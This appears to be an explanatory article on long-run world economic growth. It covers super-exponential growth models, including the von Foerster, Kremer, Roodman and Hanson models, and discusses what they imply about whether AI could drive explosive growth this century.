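# Will world GDP growth accelerate this century, and what the answer means for an AI-driven growth explosion

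## What super-exponential growth is and why it bears on an AI growth explosion

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It extends gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of one country's output, to the whole world. Because what people spend on goods and services becomes someone's income, GWP also equals world population multiplied by average income. It can double because the population doubles, because average income doubles, or because both rise by smaller amounts.

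Gross world product (GWP) has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), which summarizes research for the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). At that pace the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago, by very rough estimates, doubling took about 3,000 years. Economists disagree about whether this long acceleration has ended or only paused, and part of the disagreement concerns artificial intelligence (AI), which might one day do the work of researchers and most other people.

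Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means fast. Growth is exponential both in an economy that grows by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, and in one that grows by 0.1% a year, doubling about every seven centuries. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last, for example 24 years, then 12, then 6. When the percentage rate falls, growth is sub-exponential. The total still increases, but each doubling takes longer than the last, for example 24 years, then 48, then 96.

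World population is an example of sub-exponential growth. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak growth rate to 1963, at more than 2% a year, and by 2020 the rate was under 1%. A population growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, but doubling would take 84 years at the 0.83% that Statistics Times' *World population* gives for 2026.

### The parts of world growth

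GWP is population times income per person, so its percentage growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs. Like many economists, Davidson (2021) splits growth in income per person into frontier growth and catch-up growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full report behind the summary. Frontier growth is growth in GDP per person in the countries with the most advanced technology, usually represented by the United States, where it has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. Catch-up growth is the extra growth from poorer countries closing the gap, largely by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere.

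The newest official figures put world growth a little above 3%. In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October figures were similar, at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The UN's *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) gives lower figures of 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027. The UN forecast is older, and it combines countries at market exchange rates, whereas the IMF and the OECD adjust for local prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India.

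Population growth supplies about 0.8 points of the OECD's 3.2% for 2026, leaving 2.4 points for growth in income per person. If the frontier is still contributing its usual 2 points, catch-up accounts for the remaining 0.4. But the frontier may have slowed. *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities*, by OECD Secretary-General Cormann (2025), puts the growth in GDP per person that OECD economies can sustain at 1.4% a year, down from about 2.2% in the late 1990s. If the frontier contributes 1.4 points instead of 2, catch-up would account for 1 point. The OECD includes several countries well behind the frontier, so neither calculation settles the split, but both show how much of world growth happens away from the frontier. The IMF expects total GDP to grow in 2026 by 2.3% in the United States, 4.5% in China and 7.0% in India, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global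 growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

Two of these parts of growth eventually run out. The UN (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, at which point population would no longer add to GWP growth. Catch-up growth ends once poorer countries reach the frontier. Until then, it can make GWP accelerate even if growth at the frontier doesn't change. Davidson notes that GWP growth rose between 1900 and 1960 for this reason, while growth of income per person in the leading countries stayed roughly constant. An acceleration that lasts through the century would need faster growth at the frontier, or a new source of workers to replace population growth.

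### The growth equation

One equation covers all the shapes of growth:

g = s · y^B

Here y is output, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and the exponent B is the scale effect, which sets how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, y^B is always 1, so the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so with B = 0.55 a doubling raises growth from 3% to about 4.4%. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger.

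The growth rate is the change in output per year divided by output, so the equation amounts to dy/dt = s · y^(1+B). Measure output in multiples of today's GWP, which makes y equal to 1 now and s equal to today's growth rate. The solution for any B other than zero is then

y(t) = (1 − B · s · t)^(−1/B)

with t in years from now. When B is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(B · s). Output at that moment is infinite. Since today can be any date, the general rule is that an economy growing at rate g has 1/(B · g) years left before the equation diverges.

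Under this equation, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, falls by B every year, which makes the timing easy to work out by hand. With B = 0.55 and initial growth of 3%, the reciprocal starts at 1/0.03, or 33.3. Growth reaches 30% when the reciprocal has fallen by 30, to 3.3, which takes about 55 years at 0.55 a year. The reciprocal reaches zero, where the equation diverges, after about 61 years. Each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before: 30 years from 3% to 6%, another 15 to 12%, and fewer than 8 more to 24%. By the time growth reaches 30%, output is about 66 times its starting level, compared with roughly 5 times if growth had stayed at 3%.

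The table gives the same calculation for other values of B, always starting from 3%.

| B | Successive doubling times (years) | Growth reaches 30% after | Equation diverges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | 28, 41, 60, 88 | never | never |
| 0 | 23, 23, 23, 23 | never | never |
| 0.25 | 21, 18, 15, 13 | 120 years | 133 years |
| 0.55 | 19, 13, 9, 6 | 55 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 17, 8, 4, 2 | 30 years | 33 years |

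The time to divergence depends on the starting growth rate as well as on B. With B at 0.55, growth diverges after 57 years if it starts at the OECD's 3.2%, and after 73 years if it starts at the UN's 2.5%. A disagreement of 0.7 percentage points about this year's growth therefore moves the date by 16 years.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fitted a model of this kind to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE and got a median divergence date of 2047. This is sooner than in the worked example because the fitted model implies faster growth than the world has had recently. Roodman does not take the date as a forecast of infinite output. The infinity arises because the model treats innovation as a flow of infinitely small steps that spread around the world at once. Real inventions take time to adopt, and a model that advances in finite steps produces very large numbers but never an infinite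 one. Some limit omitted from the equation, such as natural resources, may also start to bind long before the divergence date. The formula 1/(B · g) is most useful as a gauge of how quickly growth is accelerating.

### Super-exponential growth and explosive growth

Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate itself rises over time. It is explosive when gross world product (GWP) grows by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. An economy can have either without the other, because its growth rate can rise while staying below 30% or hold steady above it.

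Growth can be super-exponential without being explosive. If it climbs from 2% to 4% over a century, it is super-exponential because the rate keeps rising, but many individual countries have grown at 4%. This path corresponds to B = 0.25 in the growth equation, and if it continued, growth would reach 30% about 187 years from the start. If growth instead jumps once to 30% and stays there, it is explosive but does not keep accelerating. After the jump, the economy grows exponentially again, doubling every 2.6 years.

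Evidence that B is above zero is therefore not yet evidence for an explosion this century, because the equation takes growth from 3% in 2026 to 30% by 2100 only if B is at least about 0.4. Current forecasts of faster growth are also far below explosive growth. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it is used more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Even if the full 0.6 points were added to the 3.3% forecast for 2028, world growth would be 3.9%.

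At 30% growth a year, ten years would bring about as much economic and technological change as the last hundred. Davidson illustrates this with electrification and mobile phones. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between about 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk. By 2021 there were about 3.5 billion smartphone users, and at ten times the speed that change would have taken about four years. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their current pace if other sectors grew fast enough to keep total growth at 30%. Davidson adds that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, since that depends on its effects on human welfare and the planet.

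### Why a larger economy might grow faster

A production function is a formula economists use to describe how an economy turns inputs into output. It usually includes labour, capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and technology, and sometimes human capital (skills and experience). Technology here means knowledge, such as how to make a smartphone, rather than the phone itself.

An input is exogenous if the modeller takes its future values from outside the model, for example by using UN population projections for the number of workers. It is endogenous if the model determines how it changes. Capital is nearly always endogenous, because part of each year's output goes into new machines. It is also accumulable, meaning that its stock grows faster when output is higher. In Solow's model, labour and technology are exogenous, and technology improves at a constant rate.

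Capital alone cannot sustain growth, because each extra machine adds less than the one before if other inputs stay fixed. Davidson imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. Output would rise. A second billion would help somewhat less, and after ten billion, another batch would make almost no difference because there would be no one left to use them.

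This problem goes away if the number of workers grows along with the number of machines. Doubling the factories, the workers and their skills is like building a second copy of the world economy, so it doubles output. That doesn't by itself make growth accelerate, because output only rises in proportion to inputs.

Technology behaves differently because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Two farmers can't both use the same field at the same time, but they can both use the same method of ploughing. A second copy of the economy can therefore use the knowledge the first already has. If that knowledge improves during the copying, output more than doubles.

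Roodman illustrates this with small numbers. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double each of the four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each stock rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling the stocks multiplies output by 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. Another round on the same rule takes each stock to 42 and output to 1,764. Over three equal periods, output has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

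Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs, meaning that doubling every such input, including technology, more than doubles output. The strength of the returns determines the scale effect. Suppose that doubling these inputs multiplies output by 2^r, that they all grow at the same rate, that investment is proportional to output, and that nothing wears out. The growth equation then holds with B = 1 − 1/r. Roodman's small economy has r = 2, so B is one half. At r = 1, doubling the inputs exactly doubles output, so B is zero and growth is exponential. Capital by itself has r below 1, so B is negative and the growth rate falls toward zero.

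The example favours acceleration by assuming that a unit of investment always buys a unit of technology. If ideas become harder to find, the same research effort yields less technology, and r falls. Roodman finds that growth can still accelerate in this case, because a richer world has more to spend on research, but acceleration is no longer assured. The treatment of labour matters just as much. For most of history, more output meant more food and more surviving children, so labour was accumulable. That link broke in rich countries in about 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI could make labour accumulable again, because a computer running an AI system that could do a worker's job would be capital that did the work of labour, and investment could multiply such machines regardless of the birth rate.

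### What the answer would imply about AI

The question arose from AI forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, and in a draft report she put the chance of its arrival by 2100 at roughly 80%. Davidson investigated whether economics gave strong reasons to think that estimate was too high. If growth were certain to stay at about 3% a year until 2100, transformative AI by this definition could not arrive before then, however plausible it seemed to computer scientists. AI might still outdo every human scientist without raising growth above 3%, if something else, such as slow construction or tasks that only people can do, held the economy back.

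If growth in the world economy normally accelerates, an AI-driven explosion would be less of an anomaly. Growth of 30% a year has never happened, but a thousand years ago neither had growth of 3%, and an observer then would have had trouble imagining what could cause it. Davidson estimates that growth has become perhaps a hundred times faster over human history, and by comparison a further tenfold rise would be large but not strange. How strongly this history supports an AI-driven explosion depends on what caused the earlier acceleration. One possible cause is a loop in which new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. AI systems that design and pay for more AI systems would create a closely similar loop. Most papers on long-run growth instead emphasise a one-off structural change around the industrial revolution, and Davidson concedes that this kind of explanation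 gives less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again.

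## The view that acceleration is the long-run pattern

People who think acceleration is normal point out that the world economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger over the past 12,000 years. They consider the past century of steady growth too short to overturn that pattern. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the dispute using the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's distinction between inside and outside views. An inside view is based on the details of the case at hand, and here it suggests that world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up. An outside view is based on how often similar things have happened before. The growth rate rose sharply at least twice, after the invention of farming and again with industry,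 and hardly anyone saw either change coming. Roodman thinks forecasters who leave out the outside view are discarding evidence, though he doesn't claim that it should override the inside view.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot put the pattern into an equation for population in *Science* in 1960. In their equation, the growth rate rises with the number of people. They thought that because people communicate and share what they learn, a population is more like a single player in a game against nature, and extra members make that player stronger. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food.

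They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. It was

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until the curve diverges. In terms of the growth equation, the scale effect B is 1/0.99, or almost exactly 1, so the growth rate was proportional to population itself. The typical error was about 7%. Each doubling took about half of the time remaining, and time ran out in the year 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026.

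Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. The article was partly an argument for birth control, and it recommended reducing the average family to just over two children.

For a generation, world population was higher than the equation predicted. The equation gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, while Roodman's later series has 4.1 billion. Umpleby's bibliography lists a 1987 piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts population above the prediction even in 1994, but in Roodman's series it was no longer above by then. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, has the two diverging from about 2000. For the start of 2019, the equation gives about 23 billion people, three times the actual number, and in 2026 itself population is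 growing by less than 1% a year.

The 1960 article had also claimed that its method would have predicted doomsday well in the past. By its account, Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these errors shrink largely because the date was getting closer. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before 2026 and Elizabeth about 430, so each would have been wrong by roughly a quarter of the time remaining.

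A curve that fitted two thousand years of data to within 7% was therefore badly wrong within sixty years of publication. It failed because people stopped having more children as they grew richer, which the equation did not allow for. Anyone who now extrapolates output instead of population needs a theory of what drives the acceleration to explain why this trend could not break too.

### More people, more ideas, more people

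Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied such a theory. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, breaks it into two parts. First, more people have more ideas. Second, in the world the economist Thomas Malthus described, better technology leads to more people, because any rise in income supports a larger population until income per person is back where it started.

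This makes growth proportional to population. To see why, suppose output is A · P^a, where A is technology, P is population and a is below 1 because land is fixed. Income per person is then A · P^(a−1). If Malthusian pressure holds income per person at subsistence, population can grow only when technology does, at 1/(1−a) times the rate. If a is two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Suppose also that everyone has the same small chance each year of making a discovery, and that each discovery raises everyone's productivity by the same percentage. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to P. The population growth rate is therefore also proportional to P, so B equals 1.

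Kremer tested this prediction on population estimates reaching back a million years. He regressed the growth rate between successive estimates on the population at the start of each interval. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate of B was 1.22 for the data up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11. (The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and errors more than twice that size are uncommon.) Another of Kremer's regressions gave a B of 1.03.

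The population figures that DeLong (1998) lists from this literature allow a rough check of Kremer's prediction that the population growth rate is proportional to population. For each period, the last column of the table gives the growth rate per billion people that would produce the observed change in population if the prediction held exactly. If Kremer is right, this number should be the same in every row.

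| Period | Population at start | Average growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 million | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 million | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 0.4% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% | 0.6% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% | 0.6% |
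| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% | 0.3% |

The prediction fits the data fairly well from the year 1 onward, when the last column varies by a factor of less than three while population grows almost fifteenfold. It fits earlier data badly, because ancient populations grew much faster for their size than later ones. The acceleration was also uneven, with slower growth in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before it. A value of B below 1 would fit the whole period better, and Roodman's later estimate of B for population is 0.56, compared with Kremer's 1.03.

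Population and its growth rate could also have risen together for some other reason, since many things changed over the same millennia. Kremer's other test avoids this problem by comparing places instead of dates. It uses five regions that had no technological contact with one another after the last ice age. Ideas could not pass between them, so the feedback between population and ideas ran separately in each. The regions that began with more people went on to reach higher levels of technology and denser populations, according to the paper's summary as quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*. The density result is telling because a region's larger size alone would explain why it held more people, but not why it held more people per square kilometre.

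But five cases are very few, and the regions differed in more than size. A large landmass probably also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would raise population density whether or not large populations have more ideas. Regional histories could in principle supply more tests, but Roodman decided the data were not good enough. Eurasia dominates the world total so heavily that studying it separately changes little, and the series for the Americas before contact with Europe is short and uncertain.

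### Roodman's model, step by step

Roodman fitted his main model to gross world product, which he considers a better measure than population of how much a society can innovate. Using output also partly avoids the problem that made the 1960 equation fail, because total output has kept growing by about 3% a year while population growth has slowed. In 1990 prices, his series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are educated guesses, which the next section discusses. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but it is dated June 2020 and its data stop in 2019, so the fit includes nothing from this decade.

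In the model, the growth rate of output Y has three parts:

growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

The term s · Y^B represents reinvestment. People put part of what they produce into things that raise future production, such as tools, skills, children and knowledge, and a positive B means that this investment produces faster growth in a larger economy. The term δ represents depreciation, and it is normally negative because tools wear out, people die and societies occasionally lose knowledge. It takes the same percentage from an economy of any size.

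These two terms create a threshold level of output, below which depreciation exceeds reinvestment and output shrinks. Above it, reinvestment exceeds depreciation, and the gap widens as output rises. Roodman's preferred estimates put the threshold at about $70 million of output a year, well under the $1.6 billion at which the series starts, though the margin of error is wide. Estimated depreciation is only about 0.003% a year, which would be absurdly low for buildings or machines. It makes more sense if the stock that matters in the long run is ideas, which people rarely forget once they have spread.

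The random shocks stand for plagues, wars, lucky inventions and everything else the other terms leave out. Their effects persist because each year's growth depends on the level of output the year before. If growth were exponential, an economy that lost a third of its output to a plague would resume growing at its old rate from a lower base. With B at 0.55, its growth rate also falls by about a fifth, which delays later growth. A lucky invention brings later growth forward. When Roodman simulated alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, some economies took off by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

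To handle the shocks, Roodman used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics that financial economists use to price options. The full equation is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

where dW is a random step in a vanishingly short time and σ sets the size of the steps. An equation of this kind gives consistent results over gaps of any length. That is useful for a series in which the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Roodman chose this exact form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. He warns that it may misstate how much randomness history really contained.

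For each observation, the model gives a probability distribution based on the observation before it. Roodman searched for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most probable, and gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also tested this method and Kremer's on simulated histories in which he knew the true value of B. The estimates of B from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for his own.

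### What the estimates show

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date of divergence is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The table shows how the results change with the data.

| Data used | B | Median divergence | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
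| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| Preferred series with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 | not given |
| Preferred series with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 | not given |
| Population only, since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |

Errors in the ancient figures matter little. Roodman tried dividing the oldest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by less, then tried multiplying them by the same amounts instead. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This test covers errors that are all in the same direction, but it is less informative about errors that would change the shape of the curve, for example if historians had smoothed over ancient booms and slumps.

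Recent data matter more. Using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade moves the median date by 26 years, from 2047 to 2073. Roodman prefers the sparser series because output tends to return to trend after a good or bad year, which in annual data can look like a weaker link between the economy's size and its growth. That reason is sensible, but he calls his preference mild.

For population, B is almost the same as for GWP, but the median date is more than a century later, with a standard error of nearly 50 years. The date is later because the fall in birth rates has left population now growing much more slowly than output. Roodman also tried income per person, but the model fitted it poorly. The median simulated history diverged thousands of years before the present, because a rise as sudden as the one in modern incomes needs a very high B.

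In every version B is well above zero, and a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth at one constant rate since 10,000 BCE. This is strong evidence that growth has accelerated over the whole period. But few people in the debate believe that the growth rate has been constant for 12,000 years. The test does not compare smooth acceleration with a few separate jumps, or with an acceleration that ended in the 20th century.

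Starting from GWP in 2019, Roodman's fitted model puts the probability that GWP never diverges at about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that the random shocks would make divergence possible rather than nearly certain. The extreme figure shows how rigid the model is, because it assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. The chance that the equation is wrong is far larger than 1 in 10^69.

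### Where the model fails

The model follows history closely, with actual GWP mostly staying between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But Roodman had fitted the model to that same series, so he also ran a harder test, predicting each figure using only the data before it.

From the data up to 1700, for example, he simulated many paths to 1820. The real figure for 1820, $741 billion, was higher than 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier surge. Since 1960, however, growth has fallen short of the model's predictions. If the model were right, high and low errors would be mixed at random, and runs of errors as strong as these would arise less than 1% of the time.

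A supporter can treat these runs as long swings around a rising trend. In this reading, the industrial surge pushed output above the trend, and the slower growth since 1960 has brought it back. The data don't rule this out, but we would also expect these runs if growth had moved through separate eras, each with its own rate.

The model also has trouble with the distant past. When Roodman started it in 1 million BCE, it gave a 98% chance that the human economy would never take off, which would make our own history a fluke. He thinks it more likely that one set of parameters cannot describe humans both before and after they developed language. This is one reason for starting the model in 10,000 BCE. His explanation also implies that the way growth works has changed at least once.

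The timing formula, 1/(B · g), shows how far the model is out of line with recent growth. In 2019, divergence in 2047 was 28 years away. With B at 0.55, GWP would have had to be growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, for that date to hold. In Roodman's own series, it grew by 2.9% in 2019, less than half as much. This arithmetic is approximate because it leaves out shocks and depreciation, but the gap is much too large for either to explain.

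If the calculation starts instead from the actual growth rate of 2.9%, with the same B, growth passes 30% a year in the mid-2070s and diverges in about 2082. Even these later dates assume that acceleration resumed in 2019, and each decade of steady growth delays them by a decade.

When Roodman fitted the model to data ending in 2000, the median predicted date of the explosion was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047, a delay of 16 years. With economist Bradford DeLong's alternative series, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

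### Why steady growth needs explaining too

These failures weaken the dates more than the view itself, which also rests on a theoretical argument. Roodman built a second model, without randomness, that has four inputs: technology, capital, population and human capital. Each input receives a share of output and depreciates. He showed that constant positive growth is impossible in such an economy unless the parameters satisfy an exact equality. Normally the inputs either dwindle or grow toward infinity together.

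Roodman illustrated this with two simulated economies. Both began with 1 unit of population, but one had 0.03117 units of each other input and the other had 0.03107. The slightly poorer economy sank into permanent poverty. The other stayed almost flat for a long time, then exploded around 1800. Roodman chose the starting value to produce that date, so the simulation cannot explain why the industrial revolution came when it did. But it shows that one unchanging set of rules can produce a long period of apparent stagnation followed by a sudden take-off.

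Solow's model, the standard textbook account of growth, avoids this because its technology and labour are exogenous. The modeller assumes that both grow steadily, so output growth settles at a steady rate. In the United States, growth in income per person stayed close to 1.7% a year while population growth fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so population growth does not seem to explain the steadiness seen in the real world. Roodman concludes that acceleration follows easily from ordinary economics, and that the steady growth of the past two centuries is harder to explain.

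A common objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. In Roodman's model, the number φ (phi) measures how the amount of technology bought by each dollar of research changes as technology improves. If φ is −1, doubling the level of technology halves what a dollar buys, and if φ is −3, doubling it cuts that amount to an eighth. Roodman applies the methods of the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to American data for 1930 to 2015 and gets a φ of about −3. Even with that steep decline, the economy in his model can still explode, because a richer world spends more on research. With his illustrative parameters, this is possible at any φ above −9. Over the long run he finds little sign of decline, since a B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 0.2, close to constant returns.

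The limit of −9 depends heavily on the assumption that higher output still leads to population growth. In rich countries that stopped being true with the demographic transition, the fall in family size after about 1880. Roodman also derives a condition for economies in which some inputs grow independently of output. If population is one of these inputs and his other parameters stay the same, the limit moves from −9 to about −1.6, and an economy at −3 no longer explodes. On these numbers, the theoretical case for acceleration was sound for most of history but does not hold for the rich world today. It would hold again if AI made it possible to build up labour by investing output, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion.

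### The objection that output cannot be infinite

Many readers will want to reject this approach because it predicts infinite output within a finite time. Robert Solow, the economist behind the textbook growth model, joked that saying a quantity will eventually pass any limit is very different from saying that it "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Infinite output is impossible, but the same reasoning would rule out steady growth too. At 3% a year for 10,000 years, output would rise by a factor of about 10^128, and Roodman mentions an estimate of 10^86 atoms in the universe. Every growth equation holds over some range and breaks down beyond it. Roodman quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that when an equation runs to infinity, a previously negligible factor is about to become important. Classical physics similarly worked well until scientists had to deal with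 speeds close to that of light.

On the fitted curve, output goes to infinity in 2047, but growth reaches 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, about six years earlier, when output is roughly 16 times its 2019 level. If the projection starts from the actual growth rate in 2019 instead, output is about 70 times its 2019 level when growth reaches 30%. Both levels are finite, so the impossibility of infinite output does not rule them out. An objection based on physical limits has to show that the limits would take effect before the economy grew that large.

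The model's clearest omission is natural resources. Holding them fixed does not prevent an explosion in Roodman's four-input economy, because it only slightly weakens the returns to the other inputs. Roodman then tried a version in which resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year and production uses them up. At first, resources renewed faster than they were used, and the growing stock brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Once output soared, production used up resources faster than they renewed, and output eventually fell to zero.

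In this simulation growth accelerates, but output never becomes infinite because the economy collapses first. The infinity in simpler versions is therefore not a good reason to dismiss accelerating models as a class. Whether such an economy would reach 30% growth before collapsing depends on how fast it uses up its resources, and Roodman's numbers for that rate are illustrative.

The people in the simulation also keep investing the same shares of output and depleting resources in the same way even as the economy fails, whereas real societies might switch to cleaner energy or protect their water supplies. Roodman therefore concludes only that an economy whose growth rate depends on its size tends to be unstable and can lurch downward as well as upward. That makes the long record better evidence that growth could change dramatically this century than that it will explode in 2047 or on any other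 date.

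## The view that growth rose in a few separate steps

On the step view, growth stayed near one average rate while people lived by foraging, rose to a higher rate with farming, and rose again with industry. People who hold this view accept that the world economy grows far faster now than in ancient times, but they doubt that growth sped up steadily along the way, as it would have with a scale effect (B) above zero. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the long periods between the steps, especially the farming era, where the evidence is poor.

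### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, George Mason University economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted a step model to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, most of them DeLong's. He treats each way of life as a "growth mode" that expands at its own constant percentage rate. In the simplest version, which he set out in a May 2000 revision, world output is the sum of the modes.

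A sum of this kind can change suddenly without anything new happening. Suppose 99% of an economy doubles every 900 years and the other 1% doubles every 15 years. The total barely grows at first, but the small part overtakes the rest within about a century and mostly determines the total growth rate from then on. Hanson's best fit had four modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year | Largest part of the economy from |
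|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 |

The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best smoothly accelerating curve, which went to infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours the model with separate modes because it has eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each mode, whereas a smooth curve of von Foerster's type has three.

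Hanson suspected that the 58-year mode was only there to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. He therefore tried three modes joined by a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which lets the modes replace or assist each other to varying degrees:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is the CES power. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. For farming, a came out at 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, which Hanson attributes to industry and farming helping each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools.

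Hanson prefers this version, but world growth has since been well below what it predicts. Its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or about 12% growth a year, and only becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020. The formula implies world growth of about 5.7% in that year, rising to 8% by 2100 even without another step. Some of the excess comes from DeLong's data, which include an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. That adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, far less than the gap between 5.7% and actual growth of about 3%.

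Roodman objects that no theory supports the sum of exponentials. Taken literally, the sum implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. Even in 4700 BCE, an economy that doubles every 15 years would have been 10^132 times smaller than in 1903. Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which the exponentials describe the steps without explaining them, and a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

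### How the ancient figures are made

Most long-run studies take their ancient population estimates from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Kremer, DeLong, Hanson and Roodman all relied on it for the period after 10,000 BCE. According to Roodman, a consensus formed as authors copied or adjusted earlier figures and added evidence from ancient censuses and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. The published totals now rarely differ by more than 30%, but because authors copied one another, this agreement is weak evidence that the totals are right.

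In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane considers population figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their own view of the local economy, so estimates of economic growth based on their figures partly reflect that view.

Figures for the time before farming are weaker still. Hanson's foraging mode depends on estimates of ten thousand people in about two million BCE and half a million in about 750,000 BCE. Roodman points out that the first comes from genetic evidence, which covers only the ancestors of people alive today and not everyone alive at the time. The second appears to contain an arithmetic error, because the area and population density given in its source multiply to 9.65 million.

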